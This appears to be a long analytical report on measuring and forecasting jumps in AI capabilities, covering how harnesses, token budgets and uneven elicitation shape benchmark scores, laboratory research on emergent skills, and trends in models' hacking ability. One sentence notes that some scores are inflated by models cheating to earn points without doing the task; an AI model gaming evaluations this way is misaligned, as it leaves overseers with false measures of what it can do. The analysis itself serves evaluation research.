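ARC Prize hired researchers to build general-purpose harnesses around three public games, then tried the harnesses on the rest. On a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one. On another game, it scored 0% both ways. ARC Prize concluded that human ingenuity in the harness can produce a high score on some games without making the model better at new ones, so at first it wanted no special harness on its official leaderboard.

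A system tailored to this test can score well on it. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Tufa Labs won this year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using a system that runs offline.

OpenAI's settings are different because OpenAI had not designed them for these games. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepted that distinction in July. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but called general settings fair if every customer can use them. He saw "a potential parity issue" when developers use different settings, but found it acceptable as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

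ARC Prize now publishes both scores. It uses the standard harness to compare developers under the same minimal conditions, and it believes a truly general intelligence should be able to solve the games that way. OpenAI recommends tests that use retained reasoning and compaction, because those match how people use its models.

OpenAI has an interest in the higher number, but its argument is sound for predicting what users of a product will be able to do. Knowing that a model is weak when it forgets its plans after every move does little for safety if the released product lets it remember them. The standard harness is useful for measuring progress between generations because it is the same for both models, but it favors models that happen to write good notes in their visible replies. Part of Astra's 55-point gain may come from better note-taking. ARC Prize remarked on how precise and dense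 Astra's notes were.

The Decoder also asks whether ARC Prize tested Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features already available for Claude. If so, part of Opus 5's lead over Sol came from the setup. The rise from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 would be less affected, since both are Claude models.

### What larger token budgets reveal

The token budget can matter as much as memory. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from AISI, tested three generations of models from each of two developers (Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). All the models used the same simple harness, with compaction and the option to submit new answers after a wrong one. Each model had ten runs per task, five with feedback on whether its answers were correct and five without.

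The table shows how much the average score rose between the largest budget that evaluators typically allow and the budget in the study.

| Test | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro (bug fixes) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
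| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Coding tests are sensitive to token budgets, despite the small gains in the first two rows. Some evaluators use much less than the typical maximum, and AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the same research, reports a gain of roughly 25% on the two software tests when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. But on HealthBench, a budget more than 600 times as large made almost no difference. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code.

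The FrontierMath result is shaky because the study used only 12 problems. Each one changes the score by about eight points. The scoring was also generous. A run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, even if the model later replaced that answer with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most of the tests.

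McFadyen and colleagues added earlier AISI data on hacking. Ten models had attempted 71 short hacking tasks with 50 million tokens each, and all ten were still improving when the budget ran out. Five models had attempted The Last Ones, the 32-step range, with 100 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that about 8% of AISI's short hacking tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Those long runs cost about $10 each on average, so money isn't a good reason to stop a single run early, although the cost adds up over many tasks and repeats.

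### Newer models gain more

AISI found that newer models gain more from a larger token budget, so a small budget narrows the measured gaps between generations. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while later ones generally kept improving. On The Last Ones, the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview leveled off at a high score, compared with a low one for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

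McFadyen and colleagues compared results task by task on six of the seven tests. Newer models solved more tasks on all six, and on four of them the improvement was concentrated on harder tasks. They also solved tasks more consistently on every test except HealthBench, but used fewer tokens per solution on only four tests. Overall, the newer models improved mainly in capability and reliability, and less in efficiency.

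Newer models still did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test. They also gained less than older ones from splitting a budget into many short attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did worse with ten short runs than with one long run of the same total size. An evaluator who gives each model ten short attempts could therefore underrate the newest models in particular.

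### How a budget can hide a jump or create one

A small token budget can hide a jump. In The Last Ones, no model finished the range until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens. With a budget of 100 million, full solves rose from zero for Opus 4.6 to three for Mythos Preview. With a limit of 10 million, neither model would have finished, and the full-solve rate would have shown no jump.

A token limit affects long tasks first, because agents need more tokens for tasks that take people longer. By AISI's rough estimate, an hour-long task takes an agent millions of tokens and a week of work takes billions. For frontier models, AISI estimated an 80% time horizon for hacking of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. For models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was also about 60% steeper with the larger budget. AISI's earlier estimate, which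 used the smaller budget, was one doubling every 4.7 months. If the same ratio held for that estimate, the doubling time with the larger budget would be about three months.

A tight token limit can also create a jump. Suppose an older model needs 12 million tokens to finish a task and its successor needs 8 million. With a limit of 10 million, the older model always fails and the newer one always succeeds. With 15 million, both always succeed. The newer model is more efficient, but it hasn't gained a new ability. A similar but smaller effect occurred on the newer V8 flaws, where Sol's success rate doubled once it ran into fewer limits.

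A comparison is most misleading when only the newer model gets the larger token budget. AISI has warned that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. If an evaluator gave the older model 2 million tokens and the newer one 50 million, two equally capable models could appear to be a generation apart.

### Full scores, revised tests and unequal effort

Whether ARC-AGI-3 has any headroom left also depends on the harness. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100.00% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. According to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score depended on the Provider Adapter. GPT-6 Astra had already scored 99.9% with that adapter, so its successor could gain only 0.1 points. On the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, so a later model could still gain about 37 points.

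Tests can also change while keeping the same name. In April 2026, ARC Prize switched its human baseline from the second-best player on each level to the median player and raised the maximum level score from 100% to 115%. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that luck had too much influence on the old baseline, and that one poor level could spoil an otherwise excellent game. The change raised scores by about half a point, which is negligible for Astra but was the entire score of the best model in March. If the launch scores used the old rules, the new formula alone could explain the rise from GPT-5.4's 0.20% to GPT-5.5's 0.43%.

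ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) lists new versions of several public games on the same date. Constantin reports that ARC Prize also revised five metrics after Astra's launch, so figures copied on launch day may be out of date.

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, for example by choosing its prompts, tools and settings. Evaluators rarely do the same amount of it for every model. ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, but it had only a short time with Opus 5 and tested it on ARC-AGI-3 only at high effort. With the standard harness, Astra scored eight points higher at maximum effort than at high effort, so Opus 5's 30.2% may be somewhat low. Astra's scores on that harness differed by 45 points between its worst and best settings. If ARC Prize had tested only the low setting, the rise from Sol would have looked like 10 points instead of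 55.

Older models tend to get less attention. OpenAI studied Sol's failed games and found the memory problem, but it published no similar rerun for GPT-5.5, so nobody can say how much of the rise from 0.43% to 7.8% would remain if both models could remember their reasoning. Developers have good commercial reasons to get the best score from a new model and few to raise an old model's score, so uneven elicitation will usually exaggerate progress.

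Some scores are also inflated by cheating, when a model finds a way to earn points without doing the task.

### Checks for comparing two generations

A few checks can separate most of a model's gain from the setup's:

- Run the older model again under the new conditions, and the newer model under the old ones. For Sol and Astra, one missing score leaves about 22 points that nobody can assign to either the model or the harness.
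- If the older model is no longer available, test another model that took part in the earlier round. A rise in its score gives a rough idea of how much easier the conditions have become.
- Plot the success rate against the token budget for both models. If a curve is still rising at the limit, the score is only a lower bound.
- Read the older model's failed runs. Lost notes, broken tools and runs that stopped at a limit suggest a problem with the setup, whereas a wrong theory that the model never drops suggests a limit of the model.
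- Use the same reasoning effort, number of attempts and amount of staff time for both models, or state the differences.
- Confirm that the tasks, their versions and the scoring rules are the same, and that neither model is close to the maximum score.
- Repeat the comparison on tasks newer than both models' training data, as OpenAI did after Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench.

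## When does a capability appear suddenly inside a model?

Some skills appear abruptly even with smooth scoring and identical test conditions. Researchers have seen this mostly in models small enough to train many times and examine at many points during training. The best understood example is continuing a pattern that has already appeared in the text, a simple skill that language models learn early.

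### How a model learns to continue a pattern

Language models contain many attention heads, components that pass information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each new token, a head gives every earlier token a weight and draws mostly on those with high weights. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied pairs of heads that continue repeated patterns. Suppose a text has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the model has just read "Mrs" again. Counting each word as one token, the pair works like this:

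1. A head in an early layer adds to each token a record of the token before it, so "Dursley" carries the information that it followed "Mrs".
2. A head in a later layer, the induction head, gives a high weight to any token that followed an earlier "Mrs".
3. The induction head then raises the probability that the next token is "Dursley".

Neither head can do this alone, which may help explain why the skill appears all at once. The rule works for any pair of tokens, but it can lead to wrong predictions. On the first paragraph of Harry Potter, models became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter" after learning the rule, because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

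Olsson's team measured how much models benefit from earlier text by comparing their loss on the 50th token of a passage with their loss on the 500th. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the gap grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, then hardly changed. Before this period, the extra text made the correct token at most 1.2 times as likely; afterward, it made it about 1.5 times as likely. Induction heads formed in the same period. Loss is a smooth measure, so all-or-nothing grading can't explain the change.

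Models with only one layer can't form the pair, and never improved in this way. When Olsson and colleagues changed the design so that a single layer could do both steps, one-layer models improved too, and deeper models improved earlier. Removing the induction heads from the simplest small models eliminated almost all the benefit of earlier text. The evidence for large models was weaker, with only 15 checkpoints and no removal experiments.

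*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the removal test to somewhat larger models. Without induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance at predicting artificial sequences, while one with 3 billion did much worse but still beat chance. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, removing a head from a finished model shows only that the model depends on it, not that the head's formation caused the skill to develop.

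Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They used five sizes of Pythia, a family of models with public checkpoints, with ten random seeds per size (a seed fixes the random starting point of a training run). In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability of the correct next token stayed very low, then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. When the researchers copied the attention weights of 16 heads from the checkpoint after the jump into the one before it, the earlier checkpoint gained most of the missing performance, so it must already have had nearly everything else the task required.

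The jump came at a different time for each seed, and some of the smaller models never learned the task. Larger models learned it earlier on average. Overall loss can still fall smoothly because it averages over many such skills, which a model learns at different times.

### One recipe, two outcomes

Chance can affect whether a model learns a skill, and therefore whether a new generation seems to have made a jump. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small models at each of several sizes, identical except for the random seed, to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into two clusters, those that could add the longer numbers and those that mostly failed. The share of successful models rose gradually with size, but a graph with only one model per size could show either a steady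 rise or a sudden jump, depending on the seeds.

The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues scored answers by the loss on their worst token instead of by exact match. One change did come abruptly with size. No one-layer model succeeded, however wide, while some three-layer models did very well.

To study larger models without training each from scratch, the team took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset their final layers to random values, and trained them further on news text mixed with multiple-choice exam questions, repeating this 80 times for each mixture. When exam questions made up 5% of the text, most of the smaller models scored near zero. At 10%, the smaller models split into a group near zero and a group at 25% or above. Above 20%, they all scored around 25% or better. The split also appeared in the loss. But guessing gets 25% on questions with four options,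 so the split mainly separated models that had learned to answer in the right format, a lesser skill than knowing the answers, from models that had not.

Training a leading model many times would cost too much, so comparisons of two generations usually rely on one full training run of each. Suppose the chance that a run produces some skill rises from 30% in one generation to 70% in the next. In 49% of such pairs, only the newer model has the skill, which looks like a sharp jump. In another 9%, only the older model has it. Training the older model again might have produced the skill a generation earlier. Luck probably matters less for a complex ability such as attacking a network, which draws on many skills, unless lacking one of them makes the others unusable.

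### Thresholds in data, size and loss

A model may also learn a skill only once it has room for it. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. Each biography contained five facts, such as a birth city and an employer. Models with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing until biographies made up about 30% of the training text. Models with 410 million parameters, which had four times as many biographies to learn, recalled almost none of the facts at 30% and about 80% of them at 40%.

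Longer training barely helped below the threshold. When biographies made up 20% of the text, a 70-million-parameter model saw each one about 3,000 times and still recalled almost none of them. With the same mixture, recall jumped from near zero to more than 60% as model size increased. The jumps also appeared in the loss.

Gu and colleagues explain this by limited capacity. Training favors whatever reduces the average loss most, and at first that means learning more about web text. Each further gain on web text is smaller than the last. Once it is smaller than the gain from memorizing biographies, all additional capacity goes to biographies until the model has stored them. The theory also predicts how often a fact must appear before a model learns it:

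threshold frequency ∝ 1 / M^(α + 1)

where M is the model's size and α describes how fast the loss on web text falls as models grow. The exponent came out at about 1.15 in the experiments, close to the predicted 1.28, so doubling a model's size more than halves the frequency that a fact needs. In this case, researchers could predict a sudden change from quantities that change smoothly.

By the same logic, a larger model might learn rare technical knowledge that its predecessor did not, even from the same training data. But facts in real data vary widely in frequency and difficulty, so they cross the threshold at different model sizes. Gu's team therefore expects the overall change to look less abrupt outside the laboratory.

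In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues found that models gained some abilities only after their training loss fell to a threshold. They trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters and tested them on 12 sets of tasks. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On eight sets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which were exam questions and school mathematics problems in English and Chinese, models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. At that loss, a model gives the correct next token a typical probability of 11%.

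The Brier score, a smooth measure of error, improved on the exam questions before the threshold. But it only fell toward 0.75, the score a model would get by giving all four options equal probability. The models were becoming less confident in their wrong answers, but they were still no better than chance at picking the right ones.

Scores climbed gradually after the threshold where the skill begins, so a model just past it is barely better than chance. The improvement would look like a sharp jump only between two widely spaced models. The 2.2 threshold depends on the training text and on how the developer splits it into tokens, so other companies can't use it as a warning level for their own models.

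### Skills that arrive late

Sometimes a model solves its training examples early but can't solve new ones until much later, when its performance on them rises abruptly. Researchers call this grokking. Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (*Grokking in the Wild*, 2025) looked for it in questions that combine facts from Wikipedia. The original data had one combined fact for every two single facts, and a small GPT-2-style model trained on it showed no late improvement. The team then generated more data until combined facts outnumbered single facts by 8 to 1 for comparison questions and by about 6 to 1 for questions that chain facts together.

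The late jump occurred only on comparison questions, such as whether two places are in the same country. On comparisons that used facts in new ways, accuracy was 96%, against 59% for the model trained on the original data and about 50% for guessing. On new chains of facts, such as where someone's spouse was born, accuracy was only 7%, although it was 93% on chains similar to those in training. Using full paragraphs instead of short statements also produced only modest gains. Abramov and colleagues report the best of three seeds and measure only accuracy, so their study is weaker evidence of a true transition than the others.

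*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) objects more generally that grokking often looks dramatic because of the metric used, and that in typical large-scale training, performance on new examples closely follows performance on the training examples.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a delayed jump in reinforcement learning, a method also used by commercial developers in which a model practices tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The model wrote programs, and at first none passed every test, so rewarding only complete success would have taught it nothing. The researchers therefore rewarded partial success first, then switched to rewarding only complete success. For about 450 training steps, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test, until the model suddenly found the key strategy. With partial rewards alone, the partial score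 leveled off after about 100 steps while complete successes stayed below 0.01%. Anyone who watched only the partial score would have had little warning of the later jump.

### A stricter definition of emergence

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue that a sudden rise in scores, even a real one, isn't emergence. A program that works only once its last part is in place also improves suddenly, and they don't count that as emergence. They write that in the sciences, emergence means a system has organized itself so that a simpler description can predict its behavior. For example, engineers can describe a fluid by its pressure and mass without tracking each molecule. To call a language model's ability emergent, researchers would need to find a comparable simplification inside the network and show that it is responsible for the ability.

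One study found the existing evidence incomplete. One of its examples is OthelloGPT, a model that was trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello and formed an internal picture of the board. Another study concluded that this picture was closer to a large collection of separate rules of thumb.

Induction heads come fairly close to meeting the standard, because one compact rule covers every pair of tokens and small models lose the skill without it. The memorized biographies don't, although they appeared just as suddenly. A developer deciding whether to release a model has to deal with either kind of jump. Evidence of internal reorganization would still be useful, because a model that has learned a general rule is more likely to succeed on untested tasks.

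### From small models to commercial ones

Most of this evidence comes from models far smaller than current commercial ones. Baherwani's team studied models of up to 410 million parameters, and Gu's team studied models of up to 6.9 billion, while GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. The skills were also elementary. Baherwani and colleagues say it is an open question whether their findings apply to larger models and more sophisticated abilities.

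The experiments also changed one thing at a time, while successive commercial models can differ at once in size, data, reinforcement learning and the tools they learned to use. If hacking scores jump, any of these differences could be the cause, or several small improvements could add up to the jump. The laboratory studies show that sudden transitions can happen during training, but not that one happened in Mythos Preview or Astra.

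### What outsiders can't see between releases

The public rarely sees the checkpoints between releases, so steady progress and a sudden transition can look the same. In the invented example below, the odds that one developer's model succeeds triple from each checkpoint to the next, while another developer's model learns the skill all at once.

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
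| Steady improvement | 1% | 3% | 8% | 21% | 45% | 71% | 88% |
| Sudden transition | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 88% | 88% | 88% |

If both developers release only checkpoints 1 and 7, outsiders see the same jump from 1% to 88%. If the steady developer instead releases every second checkpoint, the largest rise between releases is 43 points, and only the first rise starts near zero.

AISI tested two checkpoints of Mythos Preview, which gives a rare view of progress between releases. In ten attempts at The Last Ones, Opus 4.6 had no full solves, the earlier checkpoint had three, and the later one had six. If AISI had tested only the later checkpoint, the jump from Opus 4.6 would have looked twice as large. The difference between the checkpoints could be chance, but the later one also did better on Cooling Tower.

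IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's statement that nearly all severe incidents with Mythos Preview occurred on earlier internal versions. Those versions may have differed in hacking skill as well as behavior.

Mythos Preview is also larger than Opus 4.6, according to thezvi, who argues that Anthropic's new ability to train at that size explains much of Mythos's lead. Anthropic credits the gains it can identify to human research done without significant help from AI, and it gave outside reviewers more detail than it published. If Anthropic trained Mythos separately from Opus 4.6, no series of checkpoints connects the two. A fair graph would then plot the hacking scores of both models' checkpoints against a measure of general ability, to show whether Mythos hacks better than its general ability would suggest.

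According to OpenAI's contamination check, Astra's knowledge ended before June 2026. The hacking scores for Sol and Astra come from finished models, so they can't show whether the ability grew steadily or arrived late in training.

### Is hacking skill a by-product?

Anthropic says nobody set out to make Mythos Preview good at hacking. *claude mythos cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) quotes the company's security team, which called the skill "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* goes further than this quotation, stating that Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks. Even without such tasks, a model can learn a lot about security from ordinary code, bug reports and fixes.

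Test results for Mythos Preview fit the by-product explanation. Its odds of success tripled or quadrupled on bug-fixing tests and rose about 12-fold on ExploitGym. The larger gain in hacking is still consistent with a shared cause, because an exploit requires many steps to succeed and small gains in reliability at each step multiply.

The explanation fits Astra less well. Its hacking results improved greatly, but its scores on several software engineering tests barely rose above Sol's, so better coding alone is unlikely to explain the improvement. Astra also got much better at working out the rules of unfamiliar games, and a similar skill could help a model find its way through an unfamiliar network. OpenAI may also have trained it on security work. Such training can help, since GPT-5.5-Cyber scored about 14 points higher on ExploitGym than the general model it came from.

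General progress probably accounts for much of the jump in Mythos Preview's hacking skill, but the evidence is mainly Anthropic's description of its own training. A stronger test would be to train two models that differ only in whether their training included security material, then compare their hacking scores. If hacking skill is a by-product of general progress, a developer can't prevent it just by leaving security tasks out of training. The developer would need to run hacking tests after every large general improvement, including one meant for office work or mathematics.

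### How to recognize a true transition

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes three causes of an apparent jump: a threshold in how the capability is measured, a gradually improving method that becomes accurate enough at some model size, and the formation of a new internal mechanism. Comparing two released models isn't enough to identify the cause, but a developer with saved checkpoints could do so.

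The developer would first score many checkpoints on a smooth measure, such as reliability per step, using the same harness and token budget for each. In a true transition, the score stays flat and then rises within a short stretch of training, while general ability follows its usual trend. Testing more closely spaced checkpoints would show whether the rise is spread over many of them, and so is gradual, or still falls between a few. If reliability per step climbs steadily and only the full success rate jumps, the better explanation is that small gains in reliability multiply over many steps.

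Repeated training runs would show how much learning a skill depends on luck. Full runs are too expensive to repeat, but a developer could reset part of a model and retrain it many times, as Zhao's team did. If the results formed two clear clusters with few between them, that would suggest that the model either learns the skill in a given run or doesn't.

The strongest evidence would come from inside the model. Researchers would need to find components that change at the moment of the jump, show that the new model loses the skill without them, and show that an earlier checkpoint gains the skill when they are copied into it. Copying 16 attention heads was enough for a simple pattern in a small model. Attacking a computer network probably depends on far more components, and the method may not work at that scale.

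Tests on new tasks would then show how general the new mechanism is, since Abramov's model improved sharply late in training on one kind of question but barely did so on another. AISI's two Mythos Preview checkpoints cover only a small part of the first check. Scores from even a few more checkpoints on the same ranges could help distinguish steady improvement from a sudden jump, without revealing how Anthropic trained the model.

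## Could these jumps have been forecast?

The developers of Mythos Preview and Astra could have tested checkpoints during training, but outside forecasters had only the scores of released models. In February 2026, those scores suggested fast progress in hacking, but not as fast as the progress seen in April.

AISI fits an exponential curve to the 80% time horizons of each period's leading models on its narrow, single-skill hacking tasks. In November 2025, it estimated that these time horizons were doubling every 8 months, or nearly tripling in a year. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, almost a sixfold rise in a year. AISI reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

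Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released in late September 2025 and had a horizon of 16 minutes, provides a starting point for a rough estimate of the forecast error. From there, the slower trend gives about 28 minutes for early April 2026 and the faster one about 40. AISI later put the frontier at roughly two hours with the same token limit. If Sonnet 4.5 was on the trend and the two-hour figure describes the April models, those models were about 7 months ahead of the faster trend and 17 months ahead of the slower one.

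AISI had checked whether its 4.7-month estimate depended on any single model. Leaving out one model at a time gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This narrow range means the fit to past models was stable, but it doesn't show that a forecast would be reliable. AISI's estimate had moved by 3.3 months in the preceding three months, and AISI describes the curve as an imperfect model, not a prediction.

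Other researchers had already found a faster pace. In June 2025, Peters (2025) estimated a doubling time of about five months from five sets of hacking tests, though each model had only one attempt per task. A later study by the firm Lyptus Research, described in The Decoder, involved ten professional security experts and found that the pace had picked up since 2024.

| Estimate | Doubling time |
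|---|---|
| Peters, June 2025 | about 5 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 (since late 2024) | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus Research (since 2019) | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus Research (since 2024) | 5.7 months |
| METR's software tasks, as calculated by AISI (since late 2024) | 4.2 months |

Recent estimates agree fairly well on how fast time horizons are growing, but not on how long they are. Peters put the best models' 50% horizon at 6 minutes in June 2025, which at that study's pace would grow to about 18 minutes by February 2026. Lyptus Research found a horizon of about three hours for two models released that month, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex. This tenfold difference equals more than 16 months of progress at Peters's pace. Differences in tasks, human times and token budgets probably explain most of it. Predicting when models will manage a ten-hour attack therefore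 requires a starting level as well as a doubling time, and the starting level is less certain.

### Epoch AI's index of hacking tests

In June 2026, Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests, most of them about writing exploits, into one index. It adapted the method behind its general index, which gives each model a single ability score and each test a difficulty, then finds the values that best reproduce the published results. In simplified form,

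log-odds of the score = a × (C − D)

where C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty, and a describes how sharply scores on that test rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The models need not all have taken the same tests, as long as enough results overlap.

Some tests have a maximum possible score below 100%. ExploitGym's developers estimated that only 60% to 70% of its vulnerabilities allow code execution under the usual settings, so Epoch AI treated 65% as the maximum. Any maximum of 50% or more gave similar results.

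On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the straight line that earlier models had followed since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). An early checkpoint of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5, which means much of the final model's lead appeared after that checkpoint.

Nobody could have drawn this graph in March, because much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which were not yet public, and the older Cybench and CyberGym were too close to saturation to show it. The index is good evidence of a jump, but it measured it after it had happened.

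### A one-off or a faster trend?

In May, AISI could not tell whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend. Epoch AI's June index predates the Astra models, and AISI's longest narrow task takes an expert only 12 hours, so neither measure is enough to decide between the two.

One test in the index, Irregular's CyScenarioBench, is a rough substitute. Epoch AI confirmed with Irregular that scores for different developers' models are comparable. Mythos Preview scored 29.2% in April, and its successor Mythos 5 scored 36.7% in June. Irregular then measured 59% for GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. The odds of success for the best of these models rose about 3.5-fold in five months.

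If Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead in April, the old trend would not have reached that level until November. Astra was well past that level by September, so Astra was still above the old trend. The argument is weaker at the low end of Epoch AI's interval, where the old trend would have reached Mythos Preview's level in July. The argument also relies on one test with ten scenarios.

These scores are evidence against a temporary jump, because new models would then have fallen back to the old trend. They don't show whether capability rose once and then kept improving at the old pace, or whether the pace became permanently faster. Either would put every later model above the old trend, but only a faster pace would make the gap grow. Measuring whether it is growing would require Astra's results on most of the tests in the index, plus a few harder ones. METR's time horizons for software tasks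 have also been doubling faster, which makes a faster pace in hacking more plausible.

### Extrapolating from public models

Trends in general ability have a better forecasting record. The best score on Epoch AI's general index has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI estimated this trend by fitting a line to the scores of 13 record-setting models, using data from September 1, 2026. The line gives 165.3 for September 3, with a 90% interval of 162.0 to 170.8, and Astra scored 166.

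Astra, which broke into Zero Energy in every completed run, was therefore almost exactly on trend in general ability. But the forecast interval covered almost nine points, or more than seven months of progress, so the forecast would have counted as correct even if Astra had been clearly ahead of trend. The scale may also have shifted a little, since Sol's score is 161 in the data for this forecast and 162 in the later comparison.

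Extrapolation also fails when the trend changes. Models without reasoning had improved by only about 6 points a year. Extending their trend to September 2026 gives a score of about 145, which is 21 points too low. At the current pace, that gap equals a year and a half of progress.

Predicting a model's score on a particular test also requires knowing how general ability translates into that score. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) compared about 100 public models and found that a few underlying measures of ability explain most of the differences between their scores. They used those measures to predict some apparently emergent abilities from weaker models, and GPT-4's performance as an agent from simpler tests.

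*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) used a similar two-step method and predicted that the best agents would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified by the beginning of 2026. The best score in February was 80.9%, and Mythos Preview passed 87% in April. An error of about three months is a good result for a forecast made roughly a year ahead. But models could already solve around half of that test at the time, and forecasters have no curve to extend when every model scores zero.

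The data behind such forecasts are also flawed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, points out that independent trends can check one another, raising confidence where they agree and lowering it where they don't. But *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) reports that many trends used in forecasting draw on the same few sources. The study, which began as an attempt to forecast capability milestones and became an audit of the evidence, also found that records of models' abilities rarely connect to records of the resources that went into them, and that tests and procedures changed over time. Hacking forecasts also share sources. Epoch AI's index includes AISI's results, so the two are not fully independent evidence that Mythos Preview was ahead of trend.

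### Predicting from training loss

A developer can start from the loss, which is easier to predict than any test score. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted the final loss of GPT-4 from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It also predicted success on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth. The formula was

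average of −log(success rate) = α × C^(−k)

where C is the computing power used in training, and α and k are constants estimated from the smaller models. If the left side halves from one model to the next, a success rate of 0.1% on a single problem becomes 3% and then 18%. A smooth law can therefore predict a jump before it happens.

The predictions were mostly accurate, but OpenAI had left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others by difficulty. The method needs several smaller models that succeed often enough for the developer to estimate their success rates. Developers lack those estimates for the hardest problems, where a sharp jump is most likely.

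Some test scores are hard to predict even when the loss is predictable. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced one cause in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, a study of five model families and twelve multiple-choice tests. They followed the calculation from the probability of the correct answer to the final score and found that each step weakened the relationship with model size. The score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 10% and the most likely wrong one 8%, so it answers correctly. A larger model that gives them 15% and 16% gets the question wrong, even though it gives the correct option a higher probability than the smaller model did. A forecaster therefore also has to predict how the probability of each wrong option will change.

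Forecasting an agent's choice between actions may have a similar problem, since a small change in how likely the agent is to choose a wrong action can decide whether a long attempt succeeds. The loss on ordinary text also leaves out much of later development, such as reinforcement learning and practice with tools, so a developer forecasting current agents would need to find a separate trend for those stages.

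### Fine-tuning weaker models

Fine-tuning, which is additional training on a task, can reveal a skill before general models show it. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) took models of several sizes that did no better than guessing on a test and fine-tuned them on different amounts of task data. With more data, weaker models rose above chance. The researchers extended this trend back to almost no task data to estimate when a general model would acquire the skill.

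The method could accurately predict some jumps in models trained with up to four times as much computing power. The computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, so a fourfold increase takes roughly 9 to 12 months. That would be enough warning for many releases. But the four tests covered general knowledge, school mathematics, common sense and grammar, for which plenty of examples exist. Few complete examples of attacks on well-defended networks are available for training, and fine-tuning a model for hacking makes it more dangerous, so the developer has to guard it.

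On ExploitGym, OpenAI's specialized GPT-5.5-Cyber scored nearly as high as Astra, the company's later general model. If the test conditions were similar, the specialized model's score was a fair, though unplanned, forecast of how a general model would soon perform on that test. It would not have helped predict Astra's performance on Zero Energy.

### Counting rare successes

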